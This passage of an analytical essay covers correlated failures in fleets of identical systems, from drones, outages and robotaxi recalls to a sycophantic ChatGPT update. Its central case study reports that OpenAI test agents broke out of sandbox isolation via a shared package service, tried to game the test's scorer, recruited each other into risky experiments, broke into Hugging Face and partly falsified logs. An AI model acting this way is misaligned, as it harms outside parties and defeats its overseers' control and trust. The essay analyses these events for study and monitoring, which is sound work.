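Cheap drones can also cost a lot in bulk. Giordano and Bitterman calculate that 10,000 LUCAS attack drones a month, at $35,000 each, would cost $350 million, and 200,000 a month would cost $7 billion, not counting storage, transport and software updates. But their figure of 10,000 comes from Ukraine, where many of the drones are far cheaper than a LUCAS. At $500 each, 10,000 drones would cost $5 million. The LUCAS estimates are a reasonable warning about the cost of a war fought with mid-sized attack drones, but they don't show that Ukraine's kind of drone warfare is unaffordable.

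Upkeep may also change the comparison. *Ready Player None?* (Sharp, 2025) found that public debate about the Air Force's planned drone wingmen had focused on the price of the airframe, while decisions about bases, staff and maintenance could add large costs. The number of spares needed would also depend on the job, and would differ between drones that patrol close to Taiwan and drones that make quick attacks from further away. The Lightning Bug's $200,000 price similarly left out the cargo plane, helicopter and crews that every flight needed.

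There is less evidence about captured technology. In December 1969 a Lightning Bug photographed another American reconnaissance drone sitting intact on a North Vietnamese airfield. According to Pacific Air Forces, some Air Force officers also suspected that enemy gunners and fighter pilots were using the drones for practice. If so, each flight may have made the next one slightly more dangerous, and perhaps crewed flights too. Neither the photograph nor the officers' suspicion shows what the North Vietnamese learned, so these records are not enough to estimate the harm.

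### Lives saved, and flights that might not have happened

The best argument for cheap drones is that nobody is inside them. By 1973, the Lightning Bug operation had flown hundreds of missions over hostile territory without losing any crew, including those who launched and retrieved the drones. Commanders also learned from some of its photographs about missiles that threatened their crewed aircraft. Drones account for 49 of the 81 aircraft on the Congressional Research Service list for the Iran war, and the only deaths it mentions are of six people aboard a refuelling tanker.

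Cheap drones could also preserve crewed aircraft, which take a long time to replace. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* warns that the United States might wait far longer than two to three years for extra planes if it took heavy losses in a war with China. Autonomous aircraft should be easier to design and cheaper to build because they need no life support or ejection seats, but the Air Force still can't quickly replace the Reaper, which has neither.

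The number of drones lost probably overstates the number of crews saved, because the Air Force might not have sent crews on the same flights. A commander who expected to lose two aircraft out of three would probably have cancelled most of the flights during the bombing pause. In that case, the drones saved fewer than 16 crews and mainly provided photographs that the Air Force would otherwise have done without.

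The same fact supports the third objection, that expendable aircraft make governments more willing to act. The Air Force converted target drones into spy aircraft partly to avoid the political trouble that followed when the Soviet Union and Cuba shot down crewed U-2s. According to HistoryNet, officials considered drone flights over another country less provocative than crewed ones. Early Lightning Bug missions flew over southern China, although the United States was not at war with China.

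Drones keep crews out of danger, but they can also let a government resume missions it had stopped because they were too dangerous, as a later case shows. After North Korea shot down an American spy plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard, the United States suspended such flights. It then had a version of the Lightning Bug drone built to do the same job and flew it from South Korea until 1975.

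Leaders still saw political risk in drone flights. When President Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit China, the government suspended both drone and crewed flights over the country, according to Ehrhard's history for the Mitchell Institute. During the 1965–66 bombing pause, the military kept sending both drones and other reconnaissance aircraft north, so the drones' low price may have had little to do with that decision.

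Loss records alone can't show how much cheap drones lower the threshold for using force, because they leave out the missions that commanders would have refused to fly with a crew. Historians would also need planning papers, including proposals that leaders rejected. Companies that run AI agents could collect this kind of evidence more easily by recording which tasks they give to agents only because a failed run is cheap, and what else those tasks put at risk.

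## Fleets stopped by one shared software fault

An operator can stop its own fleet by sending every unit the same bad file, just as a jammer can stop ten drones at once. In most well-documented cases of shared failure, a change made by the company that supplied or ran the software triggered the failure.

### A bad file on millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company often sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released one that crashed Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

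The file contained a rule with 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that applied such rules received only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list of inputs, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices crashed, and Microsoft estimated at the time that the number was 8.5 million. The outage hit airlines, banks and healthcare services, among others, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike had returned to about 99 percent of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External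 Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The faulty code had been on customers' computers for months without doing damage, because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input and Falcon never had to read it. Crash statistics therefore would not have revealed the fault. Loading the new file on a single Windows computer very probably would have, but CrowdStrike relied on an automatic checker that expected 21 inputs and approved the file. SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes.

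A spare Windows computer running Falcon would have crashed too, unless it was switched off during those 78 minutes. Linux and macOS computers don't use this type of file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

### Ten years of failures in one day

Microsoft had a similar failure on 12 and 13 November 2026, when many customers lost email and other office services for 24 hours. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that the company blamed a Windows scalability defect that it had introduced in July and not noticed. The defect presumably appears only under heavy load. The outage hit governments on several continents and disrupted airline communications. Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports estimates of insured losses from $100 million to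 $700 million.

A Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, told colleagues that the affected component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". If he meant downtime, Microsoft's allowance was about 2.4 hours a year. A single 24-hour failure in ten years would meet that average, although most customers would surely prefer ten short interruptions. A fleet therefore needs a limit on how many units may fail at the same time, as well as an acceptable failure rate.

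### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

In both cases the software was defective. A fleet can also stop because every unit follows a reasonable rule at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars waited in the middle of intersections.

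SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That may be a count of stalls rather than cars, since Fortune put the number of Waymo cars in the city in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Some invented numbers show how such a queue grows. Suppose ten remote workers each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once in five hours, so 1,000 cars send about three requests a minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut, each moving car asks once every 30 minutes. Ten answers a minute are then enough to keep only 300 cars moving, and the rest have to wait:

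| Cars in the fleet | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 170 minutes |

Spare cars would make this worse, because each would join the queue and block more road. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, made a similar point about the real event, telling Mexico Business News that the number of cars requesting help overwhelmed Waymo's capacity to respond (*California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). He considered it more a failure of operational management than of the cars' software.

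A test with one car would probably have gone well, because the car would have requested help and received a quick answer. Waymo says the procedure had also worked in smaller power cuts. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, since a car that waits in the road may never hit anything. The useful test would have been a drill in which hundreds of real or simulated cars requested help at once.

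Waymo paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they wait less at dark traffic lights. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but another event that disrupts many cars at once could still create one.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe fallback needs a minimum standard, citing the cars that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. A fallback that is only a nuisance when one car stops can block ambulances across a whole district when hundreds do.

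More than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The city's traffic police said that reports started at 8:57 pm, and one passenger described being trapped for about an hour and a half. The cause was still unclear nine days later, so nobody outside the company could judge whether testing or spare cars would have helped.

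### One correction for 3,067 cars

The best argument for running identical software comes from a Waymo recall. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is Waymo's own account of the fault to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Together, these could lead a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

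Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers looked into why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. They corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, within eight weeks of the first known case and before Waymo formally decided on a recall. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone because of the fault.

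Here a handful of incidents led to a correction in every car, whereas a ticket may teach only the human driver who gets it to stop for school buses. If the companies had used different designs, each would have had to check its own program for a similar fault.

Fleet statistics revealed this fault only because Waymo was tracking a measure that the fault affected. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The school-bus fault caused no crashes, so it did not change that figure. Testing one car beside a stopped bus could have caught the fault earlier if the test had included the circumstances that made the car drive on. A spare car with the same software would have had the same fault.

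### When the correction doesn't hold

A correction can reach every car without solving the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet.

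That shows the update didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the corrected software had been on the road for about a year. If the update had cut monthly violations by three-quarters, there would still have been 50% more violations after it than before. To judge the update fairly, regulators would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

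The same thing happened with freeway construction zones, where the evidence against the first correction is stronger. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

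Twelve of these 13 incidents happened on two days, as one would expect when identical cars meet the same unusual road layout. An average per mile would not show that pattern. A replacement sent after the first car could easily have followed it between the cones.

Waymo took its cars off freeways, wrote new software and installed it on every driverless car by 29 June, in a recall that covered 3,871 cars. Yet Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars and was still working on a remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

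Waymo could at least keep every car off the freeway while its engineers worked on a fix. It had handled flooded roads similarly that spring. According to NHTSA, an interim update restricting where cars could drive in bad weather had reached all the affected cars by 20 April. Such a restriction is often easier to get right than a repair, because engineers don't need to fully understand a fault to keep the fleet away from the conditions where it occurs.

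The second November recall went better. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

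### A chatbot that flattered everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users to an extreme degree. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. The update reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later and then restored the previous version, which took about another day.

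OpenAI explained the episode in a review published that May. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened other training that discouraged flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

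More statistics of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because people often like flattery. Testers can also easily dismiss a single flattering answer as a matter of tone. The fault becomes clearer when they give the model many bad ideas and count how often it approves. Spare copies would not have helped, because they would have run the same weights.

Going back to the earlier model was fairly simple because OpenAI still had the old weights. But it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed, and there is no reliable count of how many were harmed. Many users probably didn't know anything was wrong with the answers they received.

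### How much evidence there is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded in February that there was still little evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems. The report covers general-purpose AI, which includes agents built on language models but not software that only drives cars.

Later incidents change that judgement only slightly. The robotaxi cases are strong evidence that machines running the same program can fail together on real streets, but the cars mostly worked separately and were not language-model agents. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. The ChatGPT update involved a language model, but each conversation was separate, and the update happened before the report came out. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents communicated with each other, is the most obvious candidate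 for a case that fits.

Evidence may also be scarce because operators have little reason to publish it. When California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco objected that the company didn't have to report when its cars obstructed the street. After the 2025 power cut, Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but wouldn't say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, it also declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

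A shared failure among AI agents can be harder to notice than a taxi stopped in an intersection, because it may be spread over hundreds of companies, each of which sees only a few failed runs and treats them as ordinary errors. Cheap copies make the shared failure more likely to be missed, because restarting a failed run costs less than investigating it. If 1,000 companies each restart one agent on the same morning, the model's supplier may be the only one able to notice that the failures had a common cause.

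## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

A company can miss a common cause even when it runs every copy itself. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

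Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account of that behaviour. They found that the agents sacrificed some of their own runs to learn things that a single agent could not have risked finding out.

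### Tens of thousands of separate tests

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and a limited computing budget. Some could run for days. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

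Some tasks were impossible because the known weakness gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this and estimate that it affects 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

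OpenAI hadn't meant the agents to communicate with each other. Each worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the internet and from the other agents, but all the sandboxes could download software packages from the same internal service. An agent stuck on an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

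Separate sandboxes didn't isolate the copies, because each copy could leave notes in a tool that the others also used. To check for isolation, an operator would have to list everything that one copy can change and another can read.

OpenAI had some warning. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same service since May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the new agents had a message board by the next day.

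OpenAI had trained the research model partly while the earlier message board existed, and the company thinks this training rewarded improvised communication. If so, each new copy of the model started with a tendency to improvise ways to communicate.

### From one discovery to 700 attackers

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would check this and fail any agent that had cheated. The agents spent most of the following days trying to get around the check they expected.

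The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the message board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

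About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

Tests of single agents would have been a poor way to predict this attack. If such tests had found that 1 agent in 1,000 attacks an outside company, and 533 agents had acted independently, the chance of ten or more attacking would have been less than one in a billion. In fact, at least 480 agents attacked, because one agent's discovery changed what the others did.

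It is unclear how much the agents persuaded each other and how much they reacted alike to the same news. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or having agreed to divide the work, and 21 as wanting to help the group. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, but the labels suggest that most agents joined for reasons of their own, like the nine copies in Ezaki's experiment that all sent their jobs to the larger server.

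Persuasion mattered in some cases. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had concluded that it should not harm real systems without permission. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

### Runs given up for information

The agents called a run "poisoned" once the agent in it had seen the calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to fail that run whatever the agent did next. Risking a poisoned run seemed to sacrifice little, as did risking a run that had almost used up its budget. Agents began to use such runs for what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, in which one agent accepted that it might well fail its own task and the others got the result.

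One early experiment followed a report on 9 July that an agent's virtual computer had crashed and restarted. Other agents tried to find out whether they could cause this deliberately. One of them urged an agent with a small remaining budget to try a method that might crash its computer permanently. That agent agreed and announced the test but never reported back, and its record ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes or so, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

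In another kind of experiment, an agent shut down the program it was supposed to break into. The group had prepared easier versions of some of these target programs, and the experiment tested whether one would load in place of the original. If it didn't, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. One agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to run the test. Wijk and colleagues never saw the substitution succeed.

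A third kind targeted the scorer. Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so no agent could observe its own scoring, but it could leave behind a small program that would send a message to the board when scoring started. This did not help the agent, and a mistake could interrupt the scoring and fail the task. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on 9 July, and a few of their programs sent back a signal. The agent that had proposed the idea decided the risk was too high and deleted its own program minutes before submitting. On 11 July, with help from several others, one agent sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

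#### Recruiters

One agent organised much of this work. It arrived about ten hours after the board started, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over.

While active, the new organiser sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It turned some long-running agents into recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run the dangerous tests. The agents with the most time left could then continue longer projects.

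Some recruits were reluctant. An agent called KAM1196A promised to shut down its target, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went ahead.

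Recruiters also approached at least one agent that still had a very large budget but was poisoned. They wanted it to submit early for a scoring experiment. It hesitated, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators discovered this case too late to find out what happened.

### What a group can afford to try

A hypothetical example shows what such a group gains. Suppose there are ten ways to do something, but only one works and the other nine permanently crash the run. An agent on its own has to pick one without knowing which works. If it picks wrongly, it has found a method to avoid but can no longer use that knowledge.

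Suppose there are 500 agents. If they are isolated and each picks at random, about 50 find the working method and 450 crash, most by repeating a mistake that others have already made. If they share their results and test one method at a time, they lose between zero and nine runs, 4.5 on average, and the rest can then use the working method.

The group also does better if it chooses volunteers who are unlikely to pass anyway, because a fatal test eliminates whatever chance of success the volunteer had left. If a fresh agent has a 40 percent chance of passing and a poisoned one has a 1 percent chance, losing the fresh agent reduces the group's expected number of passes by 40 times as much. Recruiting agents near the end of their runs therefore made sense for the group, at least if its beliefs about the scorer were right. Jobe wanted commanders to decide when a drone wingman should make a one-way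 trip, but here the agents made that kind of decision themselves, without authority from anyone at OpenAI.

Repeated attacks are also harder to defend against when agents share results. The earlier example of 300 break-in attempts assumed that no run learned from another. With sharing, each failure can rule out an approach for every agent, and one stolen password can let in hundreds of them.

#### The cost of a failed run

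A failed run on ExploitGym looked like a very small loss for OpenAI, since it used some computing time and lowered a test score. But the agents kept working as they failed. Agents on tasks that no model had solved dominated the message board, and agents that expected to fail took some of the biggest risks.

A run's effects also sometimes continued after it ended. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, and the attack had largely died down before Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. But on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service. OpenAI says they used it to regain administrator access.

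OpenAI then had to rebuild an entire computing cluster and stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. The AI computing alone that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the incident would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices.

#### Why agents gave up their own chances

Training normally rewards a model for completing its task, so it is puzzling that agents risked failure to help others. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI trained the model in groups and rewarded the group's result. An agent could then learn to give up its own reward when the group gained more. OpenAI says it trained the model to collaborate, but has not said that it rewarded groups in this way.

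Another essay there, *Liquid intelligence*, proposes that models don't learn to distinguish firmly between themselves and other agents, and so incorporate another agent's text into their own work. This could explain why agents joined so readily. It fits less well with the behavior of KAM1196A, which weighed its own interest against the group's and needed persuading. Neither explanation has been properly tested.

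Much of the behaviour may need no special explanation, because an agent that already expected to fail gave up very little. Words such as "sacrifice" can make the behaviour seem more human than it was. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, objected to a popular retelling that described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations". The arithmetic of the experiments does not depend on whether the agents felt anything.

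### Agents that refused

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part. It inferred that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes two agents that turned away from the group for similar reasons, and says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of agents that refused or intervened. Many more agents joined the attack even though they had written that it was outside their task or had questioned its ethics.

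A refusal protects outsiders only from the agent that refuses. If 90 percent of the 533 agents had refused to take part, 53 would still have been available for the attack, and in the actual attack a single agent found the first way in.

An objection could have more effect if other agents respected it. One agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had hacked, and asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. If so, it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

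No agent is known to have alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and one wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in much smaller teams.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating on tasks, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. It found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This somewhat supports its view that persistence, which it had deliberately trained into the research model, made the incident worse.

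OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they cared more about understanding the scorer. The second view seems better supported, because most of the agents already had their flags. OpenAI itself says that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer.

OpenAI's account also differs from that of Wijk and colleagues on how far the agents managed to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

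In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents to coincide. But agents had been building message boards since May, so the messaging was not a one-off. Customers also unknowingly give agents impossible tasks.

OpenAI has better evidence that its test conditions were unusual. In early experiments, agents on ExploitGym were less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Running 100 times as many agents would cancel a 100-fold improvement, even if the agents did not recruit each other.

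### Did the coordination help?

Wijk and colleagues say the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. The scoring experiments are the clearest case, because an agent that had stopped running could not have used the result. But the researchers say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goal and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

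The agents often got in each other's way. They developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, but didn't always follow them. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Other agents confidently but wrongly predicted when the next wave of restarts would come.

The agents' biggest mistake was a shared belief in a check that didn't exist. They gave up runs to get past it, and OpenAI says none of this work improved their scores. An agent that ignored the others' warnings and submitted the calculated flag would have passed. Sharing results helped the group avoid methods that crashed a run, but it also spread the false belief to agents that might otherwise have tried the simple answer.

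### What the investigators could check

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation by METR and Redwood. It had them study mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, a restriction that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. This left out the earlier message boards in training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not cover how training had produced its behaviour.

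OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld the size of the agents' budgets, among other figures, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the removed material was not important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Without the budgets, outsiders can't calculate how much computing the recruited agents gave up.

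The records were nearly complete for that week. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and, for 99 of them, identified the likely sender among the roughly 1,300 agents whose records they had. Restarts had erased parts of some records, and others broke off early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere.

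The analysis is less reliable than the records themselves. There were more than a thousand records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The three researchers could not read them all, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The AI analysts made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The AI analysts may therefore have made the group look better organised, or better intentioned, than it was. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from the AI analysts' labels.

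The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the AI analysts but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so copies of it were helping to judge what other copies had done.

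## Monitoring and containing large numbers of copies

The investigators of the July attack couldn't read all the records of about 1,300 agents. A large fleet may complete a million runs in a day, so its operator has to rely mostly on tests before the copies start work and automatic checks while they run. A gap in the tests or checks that hardly matters for one copy can let through a lot of harm over a million runs.

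### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times and finds no harmful act. The 3/*n* rule for aircraft tests, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies here too. If the true rate of harm were 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 for this test, *n* runs would produce no harmful act only about 5 percent of the time.

If none of 3,000 test runs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful runs is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but a million runs could still include about 1,000 harmful ones.

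Because copies are cheap, a developer can test an AI system far more times than anyone could test-fly a new aircraft. At $2 a run, 3 million test runs cost $6 million. If none of them were harmful, the developer could expect at most about one harmful run per million.

The rule works only if each test run is an independent sample of the work the fleet will do. If the developer repeats 30 tasks 100 times each, and harm depends mostly on the task, it learns little more from the 3,000 runs than it would from 30. Up to about one real task in ten could still lead to harm. Tests of single copies also miss anything that happens only when copies interact, such as the message board in July.

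### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A developer can estimate the risk of failure even from a test that produced no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. They could often calculate this chance directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

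Most of the risk tends to come from the few worst prompts, and a larger collection of prompts will usually contain worse ones. Write *Q*(*n*) for the chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt in a typical collection of *n*. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large collections:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* ÷ *n*^*k*

They estimate *C* and *k* from the ten worst prompts in the test, then put in the number of prompts they expect after release.

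An invented example is easier to follow. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a chance of 10^−8 of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the formula it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
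| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models from Anthropic. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

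Researchers forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance under any instruction were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the error rose to 14 points in the cases where developers need a forecast, when no test instruction had yet made the model favour the bad answer.

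The method assumes that prompts after release will be like the test prompts, only more numerous. But real users change their requests, partly in response to what the model does. The experiments also covered only single answers. An agent can do harm in many ways over hundreds of steps, so a developer can't calculate the probability of one harmful answer, and running each task many times costs much more than sampling single answers. A high forecast of harm seems a good reason to delay a release, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that the release is safe.

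New kinds of work can cause failures that forecasts from old tests would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that had been through the company's usual tests but failed in new ways when some employees began using it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

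### A thousand false alarms for one real one

A monitor, usually another AI model, can check what each copy does during a run and flag anything suspicious. Suppose one run in a million is harmful, and the monitor flags that run but also 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about four working weeks to check them all.

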